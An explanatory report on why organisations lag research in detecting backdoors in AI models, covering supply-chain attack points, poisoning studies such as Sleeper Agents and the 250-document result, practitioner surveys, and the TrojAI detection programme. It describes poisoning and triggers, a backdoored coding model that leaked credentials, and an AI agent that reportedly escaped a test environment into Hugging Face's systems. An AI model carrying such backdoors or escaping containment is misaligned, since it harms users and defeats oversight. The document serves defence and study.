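# Industry Adoption of AI Backdoor Detection: Why It Lags Research and What Makes Organisations Act

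## Model backdoors and the controls against them

A backdoor is behaviour hidden in an AI model's weights that appears only when the input meets a condition an attacker has chosen. This condition, called the trigger, can be a phrase in a prompt or a sticker on a road sign. The model behaves like a clean one on all other inputs, so ordinary testing seldom reveals the backdoor. Some researchers call backdoors "trojans". Researchers showed how to plant backdoors in 2017 and had published methods for finding them by 2019. Organisations that use other people's models have been slow to adopt these methods.

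Weights are the numbers that a model learns in training. A model consists of its weights, often billions of them, and a comparatively small program that uses them to turn an input into an output. No programmer writes the weights, and nobody can tell just by reading them what the model will do with a given input. Training a model from scratch is expensive, so many organisations take one that someone else has trained and fine-tune it, which means training it a little further on examples of their own task.

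Some developers keep their weights private and sell access through an online service, as Anthropic does with Claude. Others release open-weight models, such as Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen, which anyone can download, run and modify. Shivam notes in *Open AI models gain industry support, but security commitments diverge* that a developer cannot recall weights once they are published. A tampered copy cannot be recalled either, and it stays in use wherever someone has already installed it.

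People share open-weight models through model hubs, and Hugging Face is by far the largest. In September 2026 the chipmaker NVIDIA agreed to buy it for about $12.9 billion. According to NVIDIA's chief executive, Huang (2026), in *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*, the hub has more than 3 million models and 18 million users, and more than 200,000 companies use it to find, evaluate, customise and deploy AI. Hugging Face (2026) reported that over 30% of the Fortune 500 had verified accounts there by March, though an account is weak evidence of what a company runs in its products.

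A model can have open weights without open training data. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) covers 2.2 billion downloads from the hub. Models whose training data was disclosed and available made up 79.3% of downloads in 2022 but 39% in 2025. For most downloads in 2025, then, users could not search the training data for signs of tampering.

### From the developer to the product

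To make a Qwen model, Alibaba collects a very large body of text, much of it from the public web, and trains the model on it. It then trains the model further to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, and uploads the weights to a hub. A second party might download the weights and compress them so that the model runs on cheaper hardware. A third might fine-tune the compressed model on programming examples and upload the result under a new name. A software firm might then build that version into an assistant that can read and change its customers' files, perhaps after fine-tuning it again on its own code.

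Chains like this are common. Hugging Face's hub had 151,448 models derived from Qwen, with 180 to 210 more appearing each day, according to its August 2026 report as quoted by Constellation Research. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem (2025)* traced the ancestry of 1.86 million models and found large families of fine-tuned descendants. Many downloads also come from groups that mainly repackage other developers' models. Longpre and colleagues found that three such groups accounted for over 22% of recent downloads.

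An attacker could get in at any step:

- Before training, by publishing poisoned text where the developer will collect it. Poisoning means tampering with training data, or with training itself, so that the model learns behaviour the attacker wants.
- At the developer, through an insider, or because the developer is itself the attacker.
- On the hub, by taking over an account, uploading a lookalike or breaking into the hub. The last is no longer hypothetical: in July 2026, Shivam reports, an AI agent built on OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and entered Hugging Face's production systems.
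- At the repackager or fine-tuner, who already has the weights and a legitimate reason to change them.
- Inside the firm, through the examples it uses for its own fine-tuning, which may come from outside contractors.

Poisoning a model through fine-tuning takes few resources. Digital Trends' *This experiment shows how easy it is to poison an open-weight AI* describes how the security researcher Katie Paxton-Fear fine-tuned an open-weight model until it reliably wrote code with a serious security hole. She needed ten poisoned examples, about an hour and less than $100.

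### Malicious files and learned backdoors

Two different things can be wrong with a downloaded model. The first is malicious code in the file. Developers have often distributed models in the Pickle format, which can run arbitrary code when someone loads the file, and attackers have hidden malicious programs in model files. This code acts on the computer, and may steal passwords or open a remote connection before the model produces any output. It is ordinary malware, and malware scanners can look for it.

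A learned backdoor contains no code. The backdoored file can have the same format, layout and number of parameters as the clean one, with only some of the values changed. Loading it does nothing unusual, and a malware scanner has nothing to find. When Microsoft announced a scanner for language models in 2026, it described the backdoor as an instruction the model has learned, to do what the attacker chose if the trigger phrase appears.

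The backdoor can therefore do harm only through the model's output, and how much harm depends on what the output controls. In a chat window the harm might be a misleading answer, but in a coding assistant it can be much worse. Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (2026) describes a demonstration by the security company ProjectDiscovery, whose researchers used a public dataset and a rented graphics processor to hide a backdoor in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They then ran the model inside Codex CLI, OpenAI's tool that lets a model work on a programmer's files. When the trigger appeared, the model leaked the project's credentials.

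### The research that made the threat credible

The supply-chain version of the attack goes back to *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017), which describes a user who downloads a trained model and accepts it only if its accuracy on a private test set reaches some threshold. The attacker wants weights that meet this threshold but give a different answer from the one an honestly trained model would give whenever an input contains the trigger. The user's test can't detect this backdoor because none of the test examples contains the trigger.

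Gu and colleagues built such a model for American road signs. A yellow Post-it note on a stop sign was a trigger, and accuracy on clean images fell by less than one percentage point. They then retrained a backdoored model to recognise Swedish signs, as an unsuspecting downloader might. The backdoor partly survived, and the retrained model's accuracy was 25% lower on average when the trigger was in the picture.

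These were small image classifiers. *Sleeper Agents*, which Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic published in 2024, studied language models. The researchers planted backdoors in the models and then applied a range of methods for safety training, the stage in which developers teach a model to be helpful and refuse harmful requests. According to Microsoft's summary, the methods failed to remove the backdoors, which weakened a reasonable hope that safety training would do so. The study did not show how an outsider would get a backdoor into somebody else's model, because the researchers controlled the training themselves.

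Attackers can plant a backdoor through poisoned web text, but for some time this looked impractical for large models. Earlier studies assumed that the attacker controlled a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1%. Larger models train on more data, so a fixed share would soon require an unrealistic amount of poisoned text. Souly, Rando and colleagues tested that assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (October 2025). They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, using about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. Each training set included 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, and the team ran every combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

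Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then the trigger (the word SUDO in angle brackets), then several hundred random tokens. The aim was to make the model produce gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise. The researchers measured success by perplexity, which is high when text is unpredictable, and counted a rise of more than 50 as a working backdoor. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, raising perplexity by more than 200. Those 250 documents held about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the training text for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the 13-billion-parameter one. Success depended on the number of poisoned documents, and it made no real difference that their share of the training text was more than 20 times smaller for the larger model.

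The planted behaviour in these runs was harmless, and the team chose it partly because it is easy to measure. In a smaller experiment, Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests whenever a trigger followed them. The number of poisoned examples again mattered most, even as the clean data grew from 1,000 to 100,000 examples.

These laboratory studies make the attack credible, but they do not show that anyone has carried it out against a real product. Anthropic, which took part in the study by Souly and colleagues, says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for models above 13 billion parameters or for more complex behaviour such as inserting flaws into code. It adds that an attacker's main difficulty has always been getting any chosen text into a developer's training set, rather than the number of documents needed. Neither that study nor the one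 by Hubinger and colleagues tested whether a backdoor planted during the initial training on bulk text would last through realistic safety training. Hubinger and colleagues showed that backdoors can last through safety training, but planted them after the initial training. Souly and colleagues planted theirs during initial training but did not test them against realistic safety training, and in a related experiment further training on clean data slowly weakened a backdoor. The closest evidence is a 2024 experiment by Zhang and colleagues, in which backdoors that made the model produce gibberish did persist, though the attacker controlled 0.1% of the data and the models had at most 7 billion parameters.

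### Three kinds of control

A file scan checks a model's files for malicious code. It can block a file that would attack the computer when loaded, but it can miss some of these files, and it does not check what the model has learned.

A provenance control is a record or signature showing who made a model, from what, and whether it has changed since. Microsoft and NVIDIA advise firms to check provenance before testing a model's behaviour, Help Net Security reports, because "no volume of behavioral testing establishes what an artifact is, only how it behaves." A valid signature shows that the file is the one the signer published, but it doesn't show whether the signer's training data was poisoned.

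Only a weight-level scan addresses the backdoor itself. It examines a model's weights, internal activity or outputs for signs of a trigger, and a good scan may reconstruct the trigger. Most of these methods require access to the weights, so they cannot be used on models available only as an online service. Scans are judged by their detection rate, which is the share of backdoored models they flag, and their false positive rate, which is the share of clean models they flag. If a scan flags nothing, it has found none of the kinds of backdoor it covers, but the model may still contain one.

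| Problem | File scan | Provenance control | Weight-level scan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious code in the model file | Can find it | Shows only whether the file has changed since signing | Not designed for it |
| Backdoor added after the developer signed the model | Does not find it | Shows that the file has changed | May find it |
| Backdoor already present when the developer signed | Does not find it | Signature is valid | May find it |

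### When a control counts as adopted

"Industry has not adopted backdoor detection" could mean that no firm has heard of it, or that several have tried it and given up. It helps to separate five stages:

1. Published method: researchers describe a technique and report how it did on test models.
2. Usable tool: people outside the research team can obtain it and run it on the models they actually use, without knowing the trigger in advance.
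3. Trial: an organisation runs the tool on some models, but no decision depends on the result.
4. Routine use: the organisation applies the tool to every model of a given kind, and a bad result blocks or delays deployment.
5. Requirement: a law, a customer's contract or a regulator obliges the organisation to use it.

Adoption here means routine use, and lag is the time from publication to routine use. It helps to separate the delay before a usable tool appears from the delay afterwards. The first depends on the research and on whoever might have turned it into a product. Only the second is good evidence of how organisations behave. A requirement can also come early and make firms routinely use a control they would not have chosen on their own.

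The starting date for measuring the lag also needs care. ABS, a 2019 scanner, was built for image classifiers, and T-Miner, from 2021, for text classifiers. Neither would have helped a firm check a modern chatbot, so it would be unfair to count that firm as years behind. Routine use is harder to date than publication because few companies announce which checks they run on models, so much of the evidence has to come from interviews and surveys.

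A long lag in adoption may be reasonable. If attacks are rare, scans are expensive and most alarms are false, a firm may do better to spend its security budget elsewhere. But a working backdoor leaves few traces, so a lack of reported attacks is less reassuring than it would be for ordinary malware, and a firm has less reason to look if its customers would bear the damage. Whether the lag is reasonable may differ between file scans, signatures and weight-level scans. Judging each case requires evidence of what the tools cost, what they catch and why the organisations that use them started.

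## What practitioners say about defending their models

Few organisations defend their models against deliberate attack, and the people who build those models give much the same reasons from one study to the next. Most of the evidence is about adversarial machine learning, which covers any attempt to make a model misbehave or to extract information from it. This includes poisoning and backdoors, evasion (altering an input so that the model gets it wrong), model stealing (copying a model by sending it many queries) and attempts to recover the training data. A firm that does nothing about any of these attacks isn't running weight-level scans, but one that does something may only be keeping better documentation.

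The studies from before 2025 are dated. They describe firms whose typical model forecast sales or sorted images, and they contain little useful information about large language models. They are still the best evidence on how firms divide up the work, which probably changes more slowly than the models do.

### Twenty-eight organisations in 2020

In *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2020), Kumar, Nyström and colleagues, who all worked at Microsoft, interviewed 28 organisations about how they secured their machine-learning systems. At each organisation they spoke to the developer in charge of building models and to whoever was responsible for securing the infrastructure, who were sometimes the same person. Eighteen of the organisations had more than 1,000 employees, and none were startups. Twenty-two worked in fields where one would expect people to take security seriously, such as finance, health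 care, government and cybersecurity. Most operated in the United States or Europe.

Of the 28 organisations, 22 did not secure their machine-learning systems, three did, and the other three, all government bodies, gave no satisfactory answer. The 22 also said they lacked the right tools and wanted guidance. The paper's introduction gives this number as 25, which doesn't match its results. Only five of the 28 had a working knowledge of adversarial machine learning.

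All 28 organisations said the security of their AI was important to the business, but only six were ready to assign staff to it. One security analyst thought attacks on models looked "futuristic" and worried far more about targeted phishing and ordinary malware.

Kumar and colleagues also gave the organisations a list of 11 attacks and asked which would hurt them most. Ten chose poisoning, four chose backdoored models and none chose an attack on the machine-learning supply chain. The zero is weak evidence that organisations were unconcerned about supply-chain attacks, because each could pick only one attack and the list cited the same paper as its example of both a backdoor and a supply-chain attack. Poisoning may have come first because people remembered Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that Twitter users had taught to post abuse.

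Many security analysts assumed that popular toolkits such as TensorFlow and PyTorch already resisted these attacks because large companies had released them. Some organisations that bought machine learning as an online service expected the provider to deal with the problem. These assumptions partly explain why organisations did nothing to defend their models.

### What gets in the way

In *Security is not my field, I’m a stats guy*, Mink, Kaur and colleagues (2023) interviewed 21 data scientists and engineers to learn why firms had so few defences. The interviews averaged 80 minutes. The participants lived on five continents, had between one and 14 years of experience, and had built models for uses including bank lending, postal forecasting, oil exploration and military intelligence.

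Mink and colleagues recruited the interviewees through Upwork, a site where freelancers look for jobs, and paid $89 per interview. They left security out of the advertisement to avoid attracting people who already cared about it. A freelancer who joins a company for one project may not know what its security staff do, so the interviews could understate how much companies do to defend their models. The researchers were looking for obstacles and did not try to measure how common each one is.

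Nearly half of the participants had not heard of adversarial machine learning, and only one had put a defence in place.

Participants learned what a project, a compliance course or a degree required of them, and almost none of these covered attacks on models. Compliance training dealt with passwords and phishing. The exception was a defence contractor who saw such attacks at work, but even this contractor's clients seldom asked for protection, and the team had to persuade them that the threat was real. Mink and colleagues knew of no commercial certificate in the subject that clients could have demanded.

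Three participants had encountered the topic at university. All three could name a threat but could not describe a defence in any detail. Others had come across the topic by chance in a podcast or on social media. Participants found the available research papers hard to follow and even harder to turn into working software.

Participants routinely measured their models' accuracy, but only one tested a model for weakness to attack. One data scientist promised colleagues a treat if they could break the model with any input. That is a good way to find ordinary bugs, but it would expose a backdoor only if somebody happened to enter the trigger.

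None of the 21 monitored a deployed model for attacks. Some watched for changes in the data or in accuracy, and some waited for a client to complain. Neither method would give much warning of a backdoor, and firms that don't look for attacks will have none to report even if they occur.

Only one participant knew of a team responsible for protecting models. The rest variously thought it was the job of the security programmer, the web developers, the IT department or the owner. A few took precautions without being asked, such as removing private information from a dataset. Others did only the tasks in their job description, which did not include protecting models.

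A data scientist and manager at a bank had never worked on a project with the information security team and described the two groups as living in "two different sets of worlds". Teams within machine learning were often separated too. Data scientists did not know how their colleagues had gathered or checked the data, and data engineers did not know which models would use it. Several participants treated data as safe because it came from a client or from inside the company.

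Backdoors are particularly hard to catch when different teams handle data collection, training and deployment, because no team sees the whole attack. An attacker may plant a backdoor during data collection, and the firm's best chance of finding it is then or during training, but the harm appears only after deployment.

When Mink and colleagues asked participants how they would defend a model, many said they would look for a ready-made Python package or a function in their cloud platform, but none of them knew of one. Some tools existed, including three model-testing libraries that Kumar and colleagues named in 2020, but they were evidently not reaching the people who would have to use them. A library for testing altered inputs also does not scan for backdoors.

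Several participants worked to deadlines that left no time for security. The defence contractor estimated that a proper defence would need three or four expensive specialists and cost millions of dollars a year. Some participants were willing to give up a little accuracy if the threat was serious, but another said a bank would refuse because a less accurate model would lose it money.

Accuracy also came first in a much smaller survey of 12 professionals in *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (Kakkad, Chung and colleagues, 2026). When asked what was most likely to suffer from security practices in a machine-learning project, 68% said accuracy, and the rest were split equally between time and overall performance. Among non-technical considerations, participants rated ethics highest, convenience second and money lowest.

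A sample of 12 people is too small to rank anything reliably, and few respondents like to tell a researcher that they care more about money than ethics.

Kakkad and colleagues recruited participants partly through posters at a 2023 conference, so some of the answers may have been given well before the paper's date of February 2026.

The worry about accuracy applies to defences that retrain or otherwise change a model, but not to weight-level scans, which leave the weights unchanged. Scanning still requires computing time, staff time and work to follow up false alarms, so the complaints about deadlines and budgets still apply.

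### How practitioners judge the risk

*Machine Learning Security in Industry* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2022) reports 139 responses to an anonymous, unpaid questionnaire. The researchers recruited through their own contacts and online communities, including one for a toolkit for defending models, so respondents probably knew more about model security than most practitioners. Even so, only 28.7% reported knowledge of adversarial machine learning. Most respondents worked for organisations in the United States or Europe, and up to 35 may have been academics without industry experience.

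About half of respondents (49.6%) thought an attack on their AI systems in the next 12 months was unlikely or very unlikely, while 17.2% thought it likely or very likely. Another question found that 17.3% said someone had already circumvented one of their AI systems. Only five of the incidents they described were clearly attacks on machine learning, and two of those were poisoning. In one case, workers assigned to label training data stalled or sabotaged the work because they feared automation would replace them. Many of the other incidents were data breaches or ordinary intrusions, or were described too vaguely to classify.

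The researchers then counted how many of seven protective measures each organisation had. Organisations had more of them if they had experienced an attack, if the respondent thought one likely, or if they had used AI for longer. Organisation size made no significant difference. Respondents who knew about adversarial machine learning also reported more measures. But the list included documentation, fail-safe plans and incident response, so an organisation could have a high count without anyone examining a model's weights.

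Being attacked may prompt organisations to add controls, but the link could also run the other way, because an organisation with more controls is more likely to notice an attack. If experience does prompt firms to act, it is less likely to prompt them to defend against backdoors, since a victim may never discover the backdoor.

Respondents who dismissed poisoning often gave sensible reasons. Fourteen replied that outsiders could not reach their training data, nine that the attack did not fit their application, and eight that nobody would bother. One organisation trained only on clinical studies it had run itself. Grosse and colleagues asked about backdoors separately but left the answers out of the paper because they considered the two attacks similar. The omission is unfortunate because the answers might well have differed. "No one can access the training samples" is a good reply from a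 firm that trains its own model on its own data, but not from one that downloads a model and has never seen the data behind it.

A larger survey suggests that many firms were in the latter position. In *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2024) aimed to compare the access attackers are given in research papers with the access real attackers would have. They surveyed 271 practitioners between April and July 2023, 201 of whom answered every question. The sample skewed towards Europe and North America and excluded people who only used services such as ChatGPT.

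Research papers on backdoors often assumed that attackers had much more access than participants reported. Only 6.6% of participants said outsiders could access their training data, and only 4.7% said outsiders could also send inputs to the finished model, which an attacker must do to use a trigger. Of 32 papers on backdoors, 20 assumed that the attacker could alter between 10% and 30% of the training data. At most 10.7% of participants took that share of their data from public sources, and 30.3% took none from them. A practitioner who read one of these papers and decided that the attack didn't apply to their own system could easily have been right.

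But 48.1% of participants fine-tuned models made by third parties, and only 24.3% used no third-party models at all. An attacker who has put a backdoor in a third-party model does not need to touch the firm's own data. Firms may also have overestimated how closed their data was, since at least 42% of the participants who called it inaccessible to outsiders took some of it from public sources. The assumption that an attacker would need to poison a large quantity of data is also harder to defend since Souly and colleagues got a backdoor into models of several sizes with 250 documents.

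Participants' knowledge of AI security had no measurable connection with whether they used third-party models, so those who understood the attacks were apparently no more inclined to avoid these models.

### What the surveys from 2025 and 2026 measure

The most encouraging recent figure comes from the World Economic Forum's *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2026* (2026), which surveyed chief executives and heads of security, among others. It found that 64% of organisations had a process for assessing the security of AI tools before deploying them, up from 37% a year earlier. Some 40% reviewed their tools periodically and 24% did so once, while about a third had no process.

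This is real progress, but the World Economic Forum's question was broad. It asked whether an organisation had "a process in place to assess the security of AI tools before deploying them". A firm could truthfully answer yes if it read a supplier's privacy terms and checked who could log in. In the survey, 34% of respondents named data leaks as their leading concern about generative AI, more than named any other, so many firms may be checking for those.

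Figures for ordinary British businesses are much lower. Fieldwork for the *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026), from the UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), ran from August to December 2025. According to a summary of the survey, 31% of businesses were using, adopting or considering AI. Only 24% of those had cybersecurity measures to manage its risks, or about 7% of all businesses. The sample includes very small firms, and a business still considering AI has little reason to have protected it yet.

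In an older government survey, reported in DSIT's *AI Cyber Security Survey Report*, interviewers telephoned 350 businesses in nine chosen sectors in January and February 2024, all of them using or considering AI. *AI cyber security project showcase* (2025), a summary by the contractor, IFF Research, reports that 47% had no cybersecurity practices specific to AI. This figure and the newer 24% cannot be read as a trend of worsening practice, because the two surveys covered different populations and asked about different things.

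In July 2026, the SANS Institute (2026), which sells security training, published a survey of 536 cybersecurity and IT practitioners. Backslash Security's *The 2026 SANS AI Survey* (2026) reports that 76% of security teams had a role in governing AI, but only 36% had a formal AI risk programme, and that 63% could not see where AI was running or what it could reach, up from 56% the year before. Backslash, a security company, sponsored the survey and has an interest in customers believing that they lack this visibility. If the 63% is even roughly right, though, many security teams could not list the models they would need to scan.

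These figures show how many organisations have some sort of process, but none counts those that scan model weights, which could be a tiny fraction of the total. There is therefore no survey estimate of adoption in the strict sense of routine use.

DSIT's *Mapping of the AI and software security services market* (2026) surveyed 50 AI-security providers and 200 software-security providers between November 2025 and January 2026. The most widely offered service was penetration testing, in which a client pays specialists to attack its systems. Most providers thought clients bought their services to protect against breaches, disruption or supply-chain attacks. Over half mentioned regulation, and just under half mentioned contracts.

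Around half of the providers attributed clients' lack of interest to satisfaction with existing measures or to underestimating the risk. Because providers sell these services, they would naturally think that clients who don't buy have underestimated the risk. Of the AI-security providers, 70% said more demand from clients would encourage them to expand their services, and 51% said legislation would.

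Interviews with 15 industry participants in *Trust and Transparency in AI* (2025) show a similar reluctance to change. One participant reported that customers had become more interested in security but that the firm's model and security systems had not changed. Organisations in 2020 had trusted their suppliers to handle the problem, but another participant's firm had asked its vendors for assurance that its AI was secure and received none, so it could not assure its own clients.

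### Ignorance or low priority

The simplest explanation for the gap is that practitioners do not know about the attacks. The older studies offer plenty of support for this, since working knowledge was rare and nearly half of one group had never heard of the subject. In the 2022 survey, practitioners who knew more also had more protective measures in place, but the survey cannot show which came first, because people who worry about attacks may read about them.

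A small interview study by Mink and colleagues suggests that ignorance is not the main reason practitioners leave their models undefended. More than half of the 21 participants had heard of adversarial machine learning, but only one had a defence. Awareness may be necessary, but it clearly was not enough for the others, who had deadlines, knew of no tools and had nobody assigned to the work.

Low priority fits the evidence better than other explanations for why organisations do little to defend their models. All 28 organisations in the study by Kumar and colleagues agreed that AI security mattered, but 22 of them would not assign anyone to it. Half of the respondents in 2022 thought an attack unlikely, and several had good reasons. Whether a firm is wrong to give security low priority depends on its likely losses and the cost of scanning, which none of these studies measured.

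But some people ranked the threat low because they had misunderstood it. One of Mink and colleagues' participants, who worked for a contractor, believed that an attacker would first have to break into the company's internal systems, even though outsiders could query its models through a public interface. The banker who never worked with the security team was relying on it as the first line of defence. Both had some knowledge, but neither had made an informed decision to accept the risk.

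In the survey by Kakkad and colleagues, a background in security was associated with concern about attacks on models, but a background in machine learning was not. A survey of twelve people cannot prove much, but the result fits the separated teams that Mink and colleagues found. The staff most likely to worry about a backdoor may never handle the model, and those who handle it may see no reason to ask for a scan.

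On balance, ignorance explains part of the gap between research and adoption, and low priority explains more. But both explanations assume that firms had something to adopt. Researchers in these studies never offered a firm a scanner that worked on its own models to see whether it would refuse. Until someone does, it is hard to tell whether firms are unwilling to scan or unable to.

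## TrojAI, the US government's programme to detect backdoors

The US government was paying researchers to build a backdoor scanner when few firms were looking for one. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the country's intelligence agencies, announced a programme called TrojAI in February 2019. Work began in 2020, and the research teams finished in December 2024. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) is the final account of the programme, which Reese had managed.

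IARPA's *TrojAI*, a short public summary from November 2024, explains why intelligence agencies cared about backdoors. They were using more and more AI, often trained by somebody else. Public training datasets were too large to police, and a backdoor might survive when an agency adapted a published model to its own task. The summary gives the example of a model that distinguishes soldiers from civilians by their fatigues. An attacker could train it to classify anyone wearing a certain military patch as a civilian.

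The programme therefore concentrated on checking finished models, which is also the problem a firm faces when it downloads one from a hub. IARPA wanted "easily integrable software" that would find backdoors quickly and accurately before anyone deployed the model.

Four organisations led the research: the chip designer Arm, the International Computer Science Institute (ICSI), the defence contractor Peraton and the research institute SRI International. University groups, including one at Purdue, worked with them. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) ran the tests with help from three other laboratories.

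The teams started with image classifiers in 2020 and moved on to text classifiers in 2021. Object detectors, malware detectors and game-playing agents followed. Large language models came last, in 2024, because the programme had no suitable open-weight model until Meta released LLaMA in February 2023. In 2022, IARPA extended the programme to cover removing backdoors as well as detecting them.

### Hidden models and a public leaderboard

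The testers built 19,264 models, in rounds, and planted backdoors in about half of them. Most rounds had three sets of models. NIST published the training set, with labels, so that teams could develop their detectors. It kept the test set hidden and used it for the official scores. A second hidden set, the holdout, showed whether a detector had overfitted, meaning that it was too closely fitted to the models its developers had worked with. The first round had 1,000 training models and 100 in each of the hidden sets.

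Each team packaged its detector as a self-contained program and sent it to NIST, which ran it on a machine without internet access. Teams could submit about every 12 hours, and the scores went on a public leaderboard that outside researchers could also enter. Nobody could inspect the hidden models by hand, so a detector had to work without its developers' help.

For each model, the detector returned a probability that the model contained a backdoor. NIST first ranked detectors by cross-entropy loss, which is low when the probabilities are close to the truth and very high when a detector is confident and wrong. Answering 50% every time gives a loss of 0.693. NIST later ranked them by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the chance that a detector gives a random backdoored model a higher probability than a random clean one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

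The switch from loss to AUC was sensible, because teams had been improving their loss without getting much better at finding backdoors. Reese and colleagues describe one team that cut its loss from 0.35 to 0.26 while its AUC rose only from 0.959 to 0.966. In another round, the detector with the lowest loss only ever output 0 or 0.92. But AUC doesn't show how many clean models a firm would wrongly flag, which is what the firm most needs to know, because that number depends on the probability threshold it chooses.

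Early results were promising. NIST's *TrojAI Round 1 Completion* (2020) counted a submission as successful if its loss was below 0.3465, about half the loss from guessing. Five submissions from four teams met this threshold on the test set. Three of the five submissions met it again on the holdout set, where the best submission had an AUC of 0.97. NIST concluded that the teams had not collectively overfitted the test set, although with only 100 models the margin of error on each loss was about 0.1.

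### Weight analysis

The programme settled on two main methods. Weight analysis is the cheaper one, and it never runs the suspect model on any input. It works as follows:

1. Collect many models of the same kind, some clean and some backdoored, and label them.
2. For each layer of each model, calculate statistics such as the smallest, largest and average weight, and numbers that describe how strongly the layer amplifies different patterns.
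3. Train an ordinary classifier to tell the clean models from the backdoored ones using these statistics.
4. Calculate the same statistics for the suspect model and give them to the classifier.

A backdoored image classifier must assign the attacker's chosen category both to ordinary examples of that category and to any picture containing the trigger. This can leave a statistical trace. Researchers at the University of California San Diego found that the final-layer weights for the chosen category tend to add up to an unusually large total.

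ICSI's version of weight analysis took about ten minutes to check a whole test set of models that detect malicious PDF files, with an AUC of 0.99. On object detectors in February 2023, it took 34 hours and its AUC was 0.75. A simpler method, which looked for a straight-line boundary between clean and backdoored weights, had an AUC of 0.99 on image classifiers from September 2022 but between 0.51 and 0.56 on the object detectors.

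The order of the units inside a layer is arbitrary, so two models trained from scratch can do the same thing with their weights in different places. This makes comparing them position by position of little use. Sorting the weights first raised the AUC from 0.54 to 0.87 for one set of models that read handwritten digits. Sorting made detection worse when all the models derived from the same original model, because their weights were already aligned. The AUC for one such group fell from 1.0 to 0.80.

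Backdoors are easier to detect in models derived from a known model, because a scanner can subtract the original and examine only what has changed. This is encouraging for anyone who downloads fine-tuned models from a hub, provided the original is clean. However, ICSI found that detection got worse as models grew, even with the same data and trigger. A large model doing a simple task has spare capacity, so many tiny changes can add up to a backdoor without any one of them standing out.

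### Trigger inversion

Trigger inversion runs the model and tries to reconstruct the attacker's trigger. For an image classifier, the scanner takes clean pictures that the model classifies correctly and chooses a wrong category. It adds a patch to the pictures and calculates how each pixel in the patch should change to make the wrong answer more likely. It adjusts the pixels slightly and recalculates many times, while trying to keep the patch small, then repeats the process for other categories. Changing the answer on most pictures would normally take a large patch, so a small one that does it reliably suggests a backdoor.

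A firm could also show the reconstructed trigger to its supplier, whereas weight analysis produces only a probability. But the search is slow, especially when there are many categories. Purdue's K-Arm cut scanning time by 62% to 99% compared with two earlier scanners by concentrating on the categories whose patches were shrinking fastest. For object detectors, existing scanners took about 50 hours per model, when NIST allowed ten minutes. ODSCAN, also from the Purdue group, took a few hundred seconds and scored 0.93 in the February 2023 round, where ICSI's weight analysis had scored 0.75.

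Triggers are harder to find in text than in images because a scanner can adjust a pixel gradually but not a word. PICCOLO, another Purdue method, replaced the unknown trigger word with a set of probabilities covering the whole vocabulary, which it could adjust gradually. It then checked whether the model was unusually sensitive to any of the most likely words. Its AUC was around 0.9 on 3,839 text models.

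For large language models, the Purdue group looked for the attacker's chosen output instead of the trigger. If a model has learned to produce a fixed sentence, each word of that sentence makes the next very likely, even after a harmless prompt. The group's scanner, BAIT, tried every item in the vocabulary as a possible first word and looked for a continuation that the model predicted with unusually high probability across many ordinary prompts.

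BAIT achieved a perfect AUC of 1.00 in the April 2024 language-model round, but that round had only 12 test models, and the backdoored ones had all learned to produce fixed sentences. In October 2024 NIST opened a round with 136 test models, and the submitted detectors scored below 0.6. The later result is a more reliable measure of how ready the methods were because it covers more than ten times as many models.

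### From good scores to a usable scanner

The holdout sets give one measure of how well the scores would hold up. The table shows the cross-entropy loss of the detector that did best on each test set, and of a model the testers trained to combine the leading detectors' answers. Lower is better, and guessing gives 0.693.

| Round | Best single detector, test | Same detector, holdout | Combination, test | Combination, holdout |
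|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images, August 2020 | 0.324 | 0.389 | 0.266 | 0.414 |
| Images, February 2021 | 0.322 | 0.323 | 0.156 | 0.259 |
| Review sentiment, March 2021 | 0.252 | 0.241 | 0.087 | 0.179 |
| Names in text, May 2021 | 0.297 | 0.322 | 0.180 | 0.188 |
| Question answering, September 2021 | 0.307 | 0.436 | 0.334 | 0.701 |
| Mixed language tasks, January 2022 | 0.326 | 0.391 | 0.304 | 0.605 |

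Single detectors mostly performed about as well on the holdouts as on the test sets, but did clearly worse on question answering. Combining detectors improved results on the test sets, but much less reliably on the holdouts. For question answering, the combination did slightly worse than answering 50% every time.

Even the holdout scores overstate how well the detectors would work for a firm, because NIST made the holdout models the same way as the test models, and the next model a firm downloads will not be made to any NIST design. When the testers ran image detectors on models from other rounds, many that had done well in their own round did poorly. One of SRI's detectors worked on the February 2021 models but not on those from August or December 2020. The group that included Purdue did better, and by February 2021 some of its detectors also worked well on the August 2020 models. NIST's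 *Results*, the guide to the leaderboard, warns that the scores "do not indicate general purpose trojan detection algorithm quality."

Detector performance depended partly on how the suspect model had been trained. Reese and colleagues found that detectors often worked well across standard architectures but were sensitive to training settings such as the number of passes through the data. The August 2024 round used models that spot malware in Windows programs. No detector met the testers' usual standard for analysis, so the testers relaxed it and examined five. These gave the right answer for 61% of models trained with a low learning rate, meaning small adjustments at each step, and for 50% of those trained with a higher one. Someone who downloads a model may not know its learning rate, and would have no reason to think it affects backdoor detection.

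The same round offers rare evidence on false positives. The published figures for the five detectors average out to roughly 83% accuracy on backdoored models but only 28% on clean ones. The testers counted undecided answers as wrong, and a stricter cut-off would have reduced false alarms but missed more backdoors. Even so, the detectors as submitted would have been nearly useless for deciding which model to install.

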